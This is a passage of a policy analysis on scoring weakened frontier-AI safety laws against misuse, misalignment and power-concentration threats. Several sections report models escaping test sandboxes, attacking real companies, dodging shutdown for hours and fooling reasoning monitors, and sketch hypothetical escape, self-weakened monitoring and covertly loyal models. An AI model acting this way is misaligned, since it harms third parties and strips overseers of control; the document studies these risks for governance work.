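Suppose an evaluator expects the danger of a deliberate epidemic to stay constant for ten years after a capable model first appears. A five-month delay would then remove about 4% of the harm (5 months out of 120). Even with a perfectly enforced release duty, the testing provision would score about 4, well below the 9 in the illustrative bill, unless people used the five months to make themselves safer afterwards.

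### What the delay can buy

Supporters of release duties answer that defenders can use those months. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it described as the first model able to build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish on its own. Anthropic gave it only to trusted defenders, through Project Glasswing. Fasano and colleagues report that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before GLM-5.3 made similar abilities widely available about five months later.

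Even a short lag between closed and open models can mean a large difference in ability. When GLM-5.2 came out in June, the US government's testing center, CAISI, judged it probably the most capable open model at cyber tasks but still significantly weaker than the strongest closed American ones. The advantage also continues with each new generation of models if open models always trail by five months, because defenders with early access then always have tools five months ahead of anything attackers can download.

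But finding a flaw helps only if the fix reaches people's computers before an attacker exploits the flaw, and publishing a fix can show attackers where to look. In Epoch AI's Firefox experiment, GLM-5.3 studied fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users, and it built working attacks on all six versions released between September 17 and October 26. The fastest took 12 hours, while Firefox updates weekly. The same approach failed against Google's Chrome despite about $100,000 of computing, though Ament and colleagues warn that better prompts or a stronger open model might succeed. They make no claim about whether open models favor attackers or defenders overall.

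The delay argument therefore works only if defenders get the strongest models before attackers do, with a lead longer than the time it takes to find flaws, repair them and distribute the repairs. The repairs must reach small hospitals and local utilities as well as large technology companies. In the meantime, the closed model's safeguards must hold and nobody must steal its weights. These conditions look achievable for well-maintained software, at least some of the time.

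They look much harder to meet in biology. A browser company can send a repair to its users within days, but a government can't develop and distribute a vaccine, or improve the ventilation in most public buildings, in 93 days. There is also less evidence about the size of the gap in biology. SaferAI placed GLM-5.2 a few months behind leading closed models on biology tasks, and AISI cautions against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its cyber results. Someone who mainly fears cyberattacks can give testing a high score even if open models catch up quickly, while someone who mainly fears an epidemic would need a longer gap or rules that also cover the leading open models.

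### How Mythos changed American policy

Before Mythos, the Trump administration had spent months dismissing national security concerns about AI and trying to override state safety laws, according to Bullock. Afterwards, senior officials considered requiring licenses for frontier models, much as the Food and Drug Administration approves drugs.

The White House's executive order of June 2, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, was milder. It told agencies to develop a classified test of cyber abilities and a voluntary arrangement with developers that would let the government examine the most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners received them. Earlier drafts had provided for 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The order specified that it did not authorize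 mandatory licensing.

Ten days later the administration did restrict a model by law, using export controls to forbid Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to Fable 5, a model in the same class as Mythos. Bullock writes that this amounted to an order to withdraw Fable 5 from the public.

The June order concentrates on testing, early access and repairing software. It contains no shutdown duty, incident reporting duty, whistleblower protection or requirement to publish a safety framework. One would expect this pattern if a misuse scare had made testing in particular a higher priority. But a president can't create most of those other duties without Congress, so the order's focus may partly reflect the limits of presidential power. Kinza Yasar of TechTarget offers another explanation, that security threats fit existing agencies and rules better than problems such as concentration of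 power do.

Mythos had a broader effect in Congress, where Representative Lori Trahan cited the model's cyber abilities as a reason for supporting the Great American AI Act, which would also require incident reports, published frameworks and independent audits. The episode is therefore decent evidence that fear of misuse makes officials want to see a model before its release, but weaker evidence that it makes them care less about other provisions.

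Officials did not welcome every tester, either. The administration had asked American developers not to share new models with AISI before release, and dropped the request only in October, according to a Telegraph report relayed in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

Leading companies agreed to the voluntary arrangement in August, but the White House did not publish it, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* later noted. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, reports that the arrangement appears to leave out open-weight models. It would also reportedly limit how much the developer's employees can use a model during the 30-day review, which matters more for misalignment than for misuse.

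## Misalignment: the case for oversight inside the company

People who mainly fear misalignment worry about what a model does before any customer can use it. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) define internal deployment as making an AI system available only to the organization that developed it. They expect the most capable systems to be used internally first, and some never to be released. OpenAI, for example, had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it.

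### A loss of control before release

Suppose that in the earlier example, where copies of a model weaken their own monitoring and escape, the company finishes training in January and plans to release the model in July. The copies begin changing the monitoring code in March, and the engineers approve the changes because there are too many to read closely. By May some copies are running on outside servers. If a law requires test results at release, they arrive in July, two months later.

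Stix and colleagues give several reasons to think the months before a model's release could be more dangerous than the months after. A company can start using a model internally before adding the safeguards it would include for customers. Safeguards often make a model less useful, so staff have a motive to leave them off. A company also has less to lose commercially from an unsafe internal tool than from an unsafe product. And the model may have permissions that no customer would get, such as the ability to edit the code that trains or monitors its successors.

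In 2025 there was no public evidence about how much access companies gave their internal models, so this part of the argument was conjecture. OpenAI has since described its own practice in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). According to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, a model used by OpenAI staff can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and infrastructure (*OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表*, 2026).

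Whether wide access would lead to loss of control is still speculative. Stix and colleagues worry most about scheming, in which a system covertly pursues aims its developers did not intend while appearing to cooperate. Almost any long task goes better with more computing power and no interruptions, so a system might seek both, whatever its final aim. If it also helps design its successor, people may understand each new generation less well than the last. When they wrote, experimenters had seen only incompetent scheming, and only in controlled settings.

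A duty that starts at public release comes too late in this example, and it never starts for a model that the company keeps to itself. Stix and colleagues read more than 20 enacted and proposed legal texts and found that most could be interpreted so that "deploy" covers internal use. California's SB 53 rules out that reading by defining deployment as making a model available to a third party. It separately requires large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule, according to a California Legislature analysis. The company in the example might have to send one in April, while all the copies were still on its own machines. But the law doesn't give the officials who read the summary the power to stop the work.

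A duty could also start during training. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, says that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. (Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks.) Very early duties raise a problem, because a company often has to run a model to find out how it behaves. Any ban on internal use would therefore have to exempt testing, even though several models did real damage during tests in 2026.

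### The 2026 test incidents

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills on machines that it had tried to cut off from the internet. The models got out through an internal service that supplied software packages, and separate agents used the same service to leave each other messages. The models then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* states that the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents, and that OpenAI, by its own account, learned of it from Hugging Face. The model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI had no plans to release, so a legal duty triggered by release would never have applied to it.

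Anthropic found four incidents of its own and analyzed them in September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. All four happened in hacking exercises built by the same outside partner. According to the instructions, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

| Model | What it did |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then used a password from one of them to enter a security company's database |
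| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, copied user data and deleted records |
| Internal research model | Broke into outside accounts, then stopped when it realized they were real |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task |

Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to misalignment. After more analysis, it concluded that the models had explained away evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. Its researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points midway through the incident with clearer signs that it was on the real internet, and the model kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic found no coordination between copies, no hidden goals and no attempt at concealment. The incidents therefore support the early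 part of the example, in which a model gets around obstacles, much more than the later part, in which it deceives the people watching it.

Anthropic believes none of this would have happened if the test machines had been offline as intended. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a separate case where that safeguard would not have helped, because AISI deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a test and the model took unauthorized actions. Misaligned behavior also occurs outside hacking tests. OpenAI replayed cases from ordinary internal use with an improved monitor, which caught considerably more misaligned actions than before. The minor ones it missed included a case where a model found that something it had been using was gone and tried, without good reason, to log in to other employees' machines.

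### Which provisions would have applied

SB 53 was already in force, but its reporting duty covers a loss of control only if somebody is hurt, as Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) explains. On a plain reading, the law did not require a report of any of Anthropic's four incidents. The separate category for models that deceive their developer is narrow because the deception must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk", as Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025) notes. OpenAI's July incident comes closer to that category because the company's models defeated its controls, but a model can defeat a control without deceiving anyone.

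Legislators created part of this gap when they weakened the bill. According to the California State Assembly analysis, late amendments limited some categories of incident to those that result in harm. Someone who fears misalignment wants reports of near misses above all, because a serious loss of control might leave no chance to learn from it. If a similar change cut incident reporting's misalignment score in the illustrative bill from 4 to 1, retention for someone who fears only misalignment would fall from 45% to 30%, even though the clause would remain. The same amendments removed internal-use risk assessments from public view and left the state with confidential summaries. That matters less to someone who fears misalignment, provided that somebody in government reads the summaries and can act on them.

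Voluntary disclosure achieved part of what a reporting duty is meant to achieve. OpenAI announced its incident on July 21. Nine days later, Anthropic cited that announcement in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and urged other developers to search their own records. But companies can choose what to disclose. California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that its agents had escaped containment more than 80 times (Katz, *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*, 2026). The state also claims that OpenAI disclosed only 28 of these incidents, according to Focal News (*California Sues OpenAI, Alleging 80+ Agent Escapes and Breaches at Government Agencies*, 2026). No court has tested these allegations. If they are true, a duty that covered escapes without injuries would have required OpenAI to report dozens of incidents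 that the state instead had to uncover itself.

Even a broad reporting duty depends on the company noticing that something happened. Anthropic's incident with Opus 4.6 took place in January, but the company didn't find it until August. Its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, had missed it. A 15-day deadline that runs from discovery would not have started for seven months. A duty on internal use therefore matters a great deal to people who fear misalignment. A rule requiring developers to verify that test machines were offline, and to monitor models while they ran, would have addressed the cause of the incidents and also revealed incidents for the company to report.

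The remaining provisions would have done less. Testing before release offers limited protection when the incidents happen during the tests, and Anthropic's pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment this severe. Whistleblower protections could have helped if employees had seen the signs of earlier escapes that, according to California's complaint, OpenAI "ignored or missed". A published framework helps here only if it covers internal use, and the risk process in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers internally deployed models only "in some cases". The government would have learned from compute reporting that a large model was in training, but not how it behaved.

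### What a shutdown clause requires

California's vetoed SB 1047 included a shutdown clause, which Maginative's *Gov. Newsom Signs SB 53, Establishing AI Safety Reporting Requirements* calls a "kill switch requirement". The clause would have applied before training began, which suits this threat model well. The developer, rather than the state, would have controlled the shutdown. It would have needed the ability to promptly halt the training run, the finished model and any modified versions, and it would have had to state in advance when it would do so.

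The duty covered only copies under the developer's control, so in the example the clause would be useful from January until May. After that, the company could still stop the copies on its own machines but not those on outside servers. SB 1047 also required operators of large computing clusters to be able to cut off customers, but only those using enough computing power to train a frontier model, and a few escaped copies could run on far less.

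An incident at OpenAI in September 2026 shows how long it can take people to notice a problem and stop a model. During a training task, an agent exploited a network setting to send questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reported that monitors flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the job stopped only after two and a half hours. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1.

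OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a system the company now has that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction. If someone had given the instruction as soon as the human review began, the September incident could have ended in under 20 minutes. But the system only speeds up carrying out the instruction, not deciding to give it. It would have made little difference in July, when OpenAI didn't know for days that there was anything to stop.

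### When the developer has already built the switch

Control Room acts on the infrastructure that produces a model's output, so it can stop that output even if a researcher's own program has no stop function. If Control Room fails, output from frontier research models also stops. A clause requiring only that a developer have some means of shutdown would require less of OpenAI than Control Room provides.

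If every frontier developer had built an equally good switch and was sure to keep it, a shutdown clause would add almost nothing and score close to 0, even if all the switches worked perfectly. If instead half of the harm the clause could prevent would come from developers who won't build a switch voluntarily, its misalignment score in the illustrative bill would fall from 6 to 3, and retention for someone who fears only misalignment would rise from 45% to 53%.

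The clause could still add something at OpenAI. Control Room covers research workloads, but the copies in the example were doing ordinary staff work outside the research environment. At that stage, OpenAI relies more on alignment tests, filters and monitoring. Companies can also change their safety policies. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development once a model reaches the "Critical" level of capability, regardless of release plans, but Fortune (2026) pointed out that American law doesn't require the company to do this. By August, OpenAI was rewriting its safety rules, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

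A more useful clause would specify which warning signs require a halt, who must be on duty to order one, and how often an outsider tests the switch. OpenAI has started to let outside evaluators in voluntarily. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) announced that four research organizations would evaluate the company's models, safeguards and monitoring on site. A legal duty would extend such checks to companies that haven't invited anyone.

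### Disagreement among people who fear misalignment

Some people whose greatest fear is misalignment think a shutdown clause is useless. They reason that a system capable enough to be dangerous would give no cause for alarm until it had copies the developer couldn't reach. On this view the clause scores 0, so the illustrative bill was worth only 14. The final law is still worth 9, so retention rises from 45% to 64%. An evaluator who is more pessimistic about controlling AI therefore reports that more of the bill survived.

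That result depends on the evaluator being pessimistic about only one clause. A system that hides its behavior also leaves fewer incidents to report. If the evaluator therefore lowers the value of incident reporting from 4 to 1, the original bill is worth 11, the final law is worth 6, and retention drops to 55%.

The case for oversight inside the company depends on whether misalignment will be visible while people can still act on it. The 2026 incidents give some support to the view that it will be. Anthropic's models did not try to hide what they were doing, and each run took roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, long enough for an attentive monitor to catch it. Anthropic later found that its new live monitors, which block actions as they happen, reliably caught the same behavior.

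Another of Anthropic's results supports the skeptics. Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's written reasoning after the fact, and the monitors missed the Mythos 5 incident. The model had written repeatedly that it was in a simulation, and the monitors treated this as true. Mythos 5 may not have been trying to mislead anyone, so a model that was trying might be harder to catch. Someone could reasonably conclude that a shutdown clause is worth having for current models but worth much less for later ones.

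### The view that only capability limits matter

A more radical position is that no amount of oversight will make a sufficiently capable misaligned system safe, so the only thing that helps is not building it yet. *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on an earlier version of OpenAI's policy, comes close to this view. OpenAI had promised to stop developing a model further once it reached the Critical level. The commentary objects that OpenAI would by then already have a model with critical risk, and argues that development should stop earlier, when the next step could plausibly reach that level.

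None of the six provisions in the illustrative bill stops that next step. Someone who holds this view might divide every misalignment score by ten, so that the original bill removes 2% of the harm and the final law removes 0.9%. Retention is still 45%, the same as with the original scores.

Defenders of the weaker provisions reply that limits on capability need reporting and audits to work. A government can't enforce a limit without knowing what companies have trained, and a company won't hold back if it can't check that its rivals are doing the same. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI made a similar point about competition when it proposed shared limits in late November. The company published figures on how well its models predict text, as a possible common measure of progress, but left the threshold open. Anthropic also supports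 a coordinated slowdown that outsiders can verify. The SAFE AI Act would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

The reply is plausible, but its strength depends on how likely the reports are to lead to limits. Suppose a limit would remove half of the harm from misalignment, and a reporting duty raises the chance of such a limit by four percentage points. The duty then removes an extra 2% of the expected harm (0.04 × 50%), more than twice what the whole final law was worth to the radical evaluator before. If nobody reads the reports, or if passing a transparency law makes legislators feel they have dealt with the problem, the extra value could be zero or negative.

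The retention share also depends on which duty an evaluator credits with leading to capability limits. The illustrative bill lost compute reporting and kept incident reporting. An evaluator who thinks limits depend on knowing about large training runs would add the 2 points to compute reporting. The original bill would then be worth 4 and the final law 0.9, for a retention share of 22.5%. An evaluator who thinks reports of alarming incidents will persuade governments to impose limits would add the points to incident reporting and get 72.5% (2.9 out of 4). Both evaluators fear only misalignment and want capability limits, yet their retention shares are further apart than those of the evaluators who fear only misuse (30%) and only power concentration (67%).

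## Power concentration: which provisions help and which may harm

Most provisions against misuse and misalignment rely on a company's managers, or the officials who supervise them, to act on bad news. People who mainly fear power concentration worry that those managers or officials will cause the harm themselves, so they value provisions that get information beyond the people in charge. They may also object to provisions that give those in charge more control.

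### How a small group could take power

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by the research organization Forethought, sets out in detail how this could happen. It considers AI systems that outperform the best human experts at tasks such as hacking, weapons design and political strategy. Its argument, like the earlier example of a leader who ignores an election result, starts from people's power to refuse orders. Forethought's 2026 article *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* gives the example of South Korea in 2024, when several military commanders refused orders during a constitutional crisis.

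AI systems could replace those commanders and their soldiers. Suppose an army buys robots that obey both the law and the head of state, and nobody decides which takes priority when the two conflict. The robots might then carry out an illegal order that soldiers would have refused.

A system's loyalty could also be secret. A chief executive whose AI systems do most of the company's research could order them to make the next generation covertly loyal to the executive. Each generation could pass that loyalty to the next, including to systems an army later buys. An inspection might then find nothing, because the systems would be trying to pass it. Researchers have built simple models that hide their aims, but in 2025 such deception was still basic and easy to detect.

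Even without loyal robots, a few people might have access to AI far stronger than anyone else's. They could use it to break into military systems, or to win elections and find loopholes in constitutional limits. If AI greatly speeds up AI research, a developer's internal models could be vastly more capable than its public ones, even if it releases each model only months after first using it.

One objection is that a leader bent on seizing power would remove any safeguards first. Forethought accepts that some leaders could do this, but expects that many would try to seize power only if they had an easy chance. Other powerful people would also resist losing safeguards that protect them. This reply seems weakest in a war or other emergency, when Forethought expects less scrutiny.

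### Which remedies the laws contain

Some of Forethought's remedies correspond to provisions in the illustrative bill, but several do not.

| Remedy | Closest of the six provisions | In the three state laws? |
|---|---|---|
| Disclose what models can do, including unreleased ones | Testing; published framework | Partly |
| Disclose who uses AI and with how much computing power | Compute reporting | No |
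| Protect whistleblowers | Whistleblower protections | California and Illinois |
| Search models for secret loyalties | Testing | No |
| Secure models against the company's own executives | Published framework | Only if the developer chooses to |
| Limit how governments and armies use AI | None | No |
| Buy military AI from several suppliers | None | No |
| Share the strongest capabilities among several groups | None | No |

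Incident reporting does little against power concentration because a developer's leaders won't report their own plot. Forethought wants off-switches in autonomous weapons, but a shutdown clause in a frontier AI law leaves those same leaders in control of the switch.

Frontier AI laws regulate developers, so they do little to limit how governments use AI. The EU AI Act restricts some police uses but exempts military and national security uses. The illustrative bill also does little to limit government use, which is one reason its original text removes only 12% of the harm from power concentration.

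Forethought's 2026 article focuses on this gap. It proposes that agencies log their use of AI and keep the logs as federal records, and that software flag suspicious AI behavior to a court or a congressional committee. It also proposes giving the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, more capacity to examine AI in national security. Companies would struggle to do this monitoring because government contracts often forbid them to retain any data. The only current rules on autonomous weapons are in a Pentagon directive that the department could rescind at any time.

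Forethought suggests putting such rules into the annual defense and intelligence bills, which Congress has to pass. It concedes that the rules might slow the government's adoption of AI, and that a democracy also has to survive foreign competition. Someone persuaded by this plan might put all their effort into a defense bill and say nothing when legislators weaken a frontier AI law, even if they thought the lost clauses were valuable.

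### Getting information past the leadership

For someone who fears only power concentration, whistleblower protections account for half of the original illustrative bill's value (6 of 12 points) and compute reporting for a quarter. Both can get information to outsiders without the leadership's cooperation. For example, an engineer who discovers that a model secretly favors the chief executive can go straight to an outsider, while the company's test results, incident reports and safety framework all pass through people who answer to that executive. Forethought calls whistleblower protections a failsafe for cases where other kinds of transparency fail.

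If the president is the one abusing power, a report to a federal agency may go to a presidential ally. Forethought therefore wants information to reach legislators from all major parties as well as independent auditors.

The law must also protect reports about conduct that is dangerous but legal. Forethought points out, for example, that building a secret loyalty into a model may not be a crime. LawAI, a legal research institute, quotes an open letter in which AI company employees complained that ordinary whistleblower protections "focus on illegal activity". A bipartisan Senate bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, aims to fill such gaps.

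California's SB 53 only partly fills the gaps in whistleblower protection. It protects reports of a specific and substantial danger arising from "catastrophic risk", but its definition of that term doesn't describe a seizure of power. If an engineer discovers that a model secretly obeys the chief executive, the model hasn't obviously evaded its developer's control. It might be evading a customer's control, but the engineer would still need reason to expect mass casualties or a billion dollars of damage to be protected.

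Whistleblower protections also work only if employees know about the wrongdoing. If AI systems replace the engineers, perhaps nobody will see any secret instructions. Forethought suggests configuring AI systems to alert independent parties when someone asks for help with a coup, but a system loyal to the plotters would presumably not send the alert.

Compute reporting depends less on employees, because a cloud company can tell the authorities that a customer is using an extraordinary amount of computing power even if the customer's leaders want to hide it. Forethought wants outsiders to know who is using AI systems, for what, and with how much computing power. A rule limited to large training runs would tell them much less. It would miss a leader who runs millions of copies of a finished model, and a developer with its own data centers would report on itself. If the reports go to a single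 agency, they also offer little protection against the government that controls it. Someone could reasonably score this rule below the 3 it gets in the illustrative bill.

### What a protection would have covered at OpenAI

On October 1, 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, the company's investigation began with a September article about a new model, Astra. The model's design was said to improve performance while making its reasoning less visible to people. OpenAI suspected the three of passing details of its internal designs to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher. Its security team asked them to unlock their personal phones and show their Signal chats. The company reportedly found that they had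 set messages to Greenblatt to disappear (Constantin, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, 2026).

OpenAI said the researchers had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the dismissals were not about safety concerns or speaking out. It had reason to worry about leaks, since a few weeks earlier authorities had arrested a man accused of bugging one of its meeting rooms.

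The researchers say they never gave confidential information to anyone outside OpenAI. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Korbak was told the problem was how he communicated with METR, a nonprofit OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni was working with other companies on keeping AI systems open to monitoring, and the researchers' letter said he had removed sensitive details before sharing material.

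SB 53 would probably not have protected these conversations, even if everything the researchers say is true. As safety researchers, they were likely to meet the law's narrow definition of a covered employee. But its whistleblower chapter protects disclosures only to the state attorney general, federal authorities, and people inside the company with authority over the employee or the problem, which excludes METR and Greenblatt. The researchers would also have needed reasonable cause to believe they were disclosing a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law, and a discussion of how visible a model's reasoning is might not qualify.

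A company policy may not settle such a case either. AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, notes that OpenAI has had a policy against retaliation since 2024. OpenAI can say it complied, because by its account it dismissed the three for mishandling information, not for raising concerns. A court would have to work out the company's real motive, which could be difficult if the messages have disappeared.

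A company and its employees may disagree about what counts as sensitive. OpenAI fired another researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, in 2024. Zvi recounts in *OpenAI #8* that the main official reason was a memo Aschenbrenner had shared with outside researchers after redacting the confidential parts. OpenAI objected to a line about planning for artificial general intelligence in 2027–2028. If a law lets the company define sensitive information, the company can decide much of what its employees may say.

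Protecting conversations with any outsider could shield someone who leaks model designs to a rival or a criminal. A person who fears misuse might give such a broad clause a negative score. Legislators could instead limit the protection to specified outsiders who can keep secrets, such as approved auditors and members of congressional committees.

An earlier episode at OpenAI may make a stronger case for an outside channel. Constantin reports that twenty House Democrats, citing The New York Times, wrote to the company on October 29 about warnings two employees had given months before the Hugging Face break-in. The employees told executives that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives reportedly answered that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. If this is accurate, the warning went no further than the executives whose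 decision it challenged. Nobody in either episode was trying to seize power, but an engineer who discovered a secret loyalty would face the same obstacles.

Suppose legislators kept the illustrative bill's whistleblower clause but limited it to reports made inside the company, and this reduced the clause's score against power concentration from 6 to 2. For someone who fears only power concentration, the final law would then be worth 4 out of 12, and retention would drop from 67% to 33%.

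### Provisions that can do harm

A provision gets a negative score if it would increase the expected harm from a threat. The MONITOR Act, one of the three federal proposals, would require government approval before a model's release. That could stop a model that helps people make weapons, but it could also let a president approve models from companies that cooperate and delay those from companies that refuse.

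Suppose the testing clause in the illustrative bill lets the government decide which models may be released, and an evaluator who fears only power concentration scores it −4 against that threat instead of 1. The original bill is then worth 7 to this evaluator. The weakened bill, which lacks the clause, is still worth 8, so the retention share is 114% and the evaluator prefers the weakened bill.

| Threat shares: misuse / misalignment / power concentration | Retention if approval scores 1 | Retention if approval scores −4 |
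|---|---|---|
| 0 / 0 / 100 | 67% | 114% |
| 60 / 30 / 10 | 37% | 38% |
| 20 / 60 / 20 | 45% | 47% |
| 10 / 30 / 60 | 53% | 66% |

Among the three evaluators with mixed fears, the gap between the highest and lowest verdict grows from 16 percentage points to 28. The evaluator with shares of 10/30/60 now values the testing clause at −0.6 and prefers the bill without it, although the clause would still remove 9% of the harm from misuse. Retention shares are misleading when the original bill is worth very little. If approval scored −10, the original would be worth 1 and retention would be 800%, and it would be clearer to say that the cuts added 7 points.

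People who fear only power concentration can also disagree about whether regulatory approval helps. Forethought lists it among the ways to spread power, because it stops a company's leaders from acting alone. Suppose approval would remove 6% of the expected harm from takeovers by company leaders but add 14% to the expected harm from takeovers by the government. An evaluator who attributes half of the expected harm to each would score approval at −4 (0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 14). An evaluator who attributes three-quarters of it to company leaders would score approval at +1. The first would report that 114% of the bill survived and the second 67%, although they agree on how approval affects each kind of takeover.

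Provisions that restrict access to dangerous models, such as customer checks, raise a similar problem. Someone who fears misuse may see the 30-day government review in the White House's June order as time to prepare, while someone who fears power concentration may see it as giving one branch of government exclusive access.

Forethought thinks the risk of a coup is very high if a single actor controls a dangerous capability, and that sharing the capability with several trusted groups reduces both this risk and the risk from terrorists. For hacking tools, it recommends giving access first to the people who secure critical systems and having several parties monitor them. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave early access to such people, but Anthropic, a private company, chose who took part.

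### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon suggests how a government might use power over AI developers. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation 2–1 in September 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026).

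Forethought had recommended that companies write limits on government use into their contracts, partly because a government can't change a contract's terms on its own. But the Pentagon could still reject Anthropic's terms and penalize the company. If the government had also controlled model releases, it could have threatened to delay Anthropic's next model. That is conjecture, since the designation is a different kind of power from a license, but the dispute makes a negative score for approval easier to defend.

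The government's side can also appeal to a fear of concentrated power. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the majority accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. An army might not want to depend on a system whose maker can alter its behavior, even if it doesn't suspect Anthropic of plotting. Buying from several suppliers would reduce that dependence without forcing any company to drop its limits.

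Defenders of an approval power reply that courts, published criteria and several overseers can keep it from being used as a political weapon. The court record so far is mixed. In August, a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. The appeals court's decision went against Anthropic and still stood in mid-November. Judges might find it easier to check an approval decision if the law set out technical criteria and required written reasons. Forethought wants courts and legislative committees to oversee any centralized government AI project, and they could oversee approvals too.

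An approval law should also be compared with the powers a government already has. In June, the administration used export controls to force Fable 5 off the public market without an approval law. A statute with clear limits might leave officials less discretion than they have now, if it replaced the older powers instead of adding to them.

If safeguards raised approval's score from −4 to −1, someone who fears only power concentration would value the illustrative bill's original text at 10. Retention would be 80%, so the cuts would again count as a loss. But legislators could also weaken a bill by keeping the approval power and deleting its safeguards. That change alone would lower the bill's value by 3 points for this evaluator, while someone who fears only misuse might not count it as a loss.

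### The overlap with misalignment

Some people who study AI-enabled coups argue that the remedies overlap heavily with those for AI takeover. If so, people who fear either threat should reach similar verdicts on a weakened bill. Several of Forethought's proposals show this overlap. An auditor who searches a model for hidden objectives may find them whether an executive planted them or training produced them by accident. Better security makes it harder for an executive to tamper with a model and for a model to copy itself elsewhere. Disclosing what unreleased models can do would help against both threats.

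If every power-concentration score in the illustrative bill moved halfway toward the misalignment score, retention for someone who fears only power concentration would fall from 67% to 53%. Retention for someone who fears only misalignment would stay at 45%, so the gap between them would shrink from 22 percentage points to 8.

The shutdown clause, however, is unlikely to help against both threats. It scores 6 against misalignment but 0 against power concentration, because the wrongdoers may control the switch. If the other five scores moved halfway but shutdown stayed at 0, retention for the person who fears only power concentration would be 65%, still 20 points above the person who fears only misalignment. So even if most remedies overlap heavily, people who fear different threats may still reach different verdicts when legislators cut a remedy that addresses only one threat.

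Some measures also reduce one threat while increasing the other. Forethought acknowledges that merging frontier development into a single project could ease competitive pressure, leave more room for safety work and make it harder for AI systems to copy out their own weights. But it advises against a merger unless other risks make it necessary, because the project would have no rival able to check its models for secret loyalties.

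## Timelines and the dates on which provisions start

A provision can't prevent harm that happens before it takes effect. The scores in the illustrative bill leave this out, since they assume that every provision starts on the day the bill becomes law. An evaluator can correct for a later start by multiplying each score by the share of the threat's harm that still lies ahead on the start date:

adjusted score = r(i,t) × S(t,d<sub>i</sub>)

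Here d<sub>i</sub> is the date on which provision i starts, and S(t,d) is the share of threat t's total expected harm that falls after date d. If a testing duty scores 9 against misuse, but a third of the expected harm from misuse comes before the duty starts, its adjusted score is 9 × 2/3 = 6.

### What a delay does to the retention share

For someone who fears only misalignment and expects half of the harm within 18 months of the bill becoming law, the three provisions that legislators cut score 11 in total before any adjustment, compared with 9 for the three they kept.

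| Provisions that start 18 months late | Original bill | Final law | Retention share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 9 | 45% |
| The three that legislators cut | 14.5 | 9 | 62% |
| The three that legislators kept | 15.5 | 4.5 | 29% |
| All six | 10 | 4.5 | 45% |

If only the cut provisions would have started late, retention rises from 45% to 62% because the original bill was worth less. The weakened law still removes 9% of the harm. If only the kept provisions start late, the weakened law loses half its value and retention falls to 29%. If all six provisions start late, both texts lose half their value but retention stays at 45%, so the loss can't be seen from the retention share alone.

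Timelines can affect a verdict more than threat shares do. When no provisions were delayed, verdicts on the illustrative bill ranged only from 30% to 67%, whichever threats the evaluator feared. With delays, an evaluator who expects 90% of the harm in the first 18 months would report that 89% of the bill's value survived if the provisions that were cut were the ones due to start late, but only 8% if the late provisions were the ones kept.

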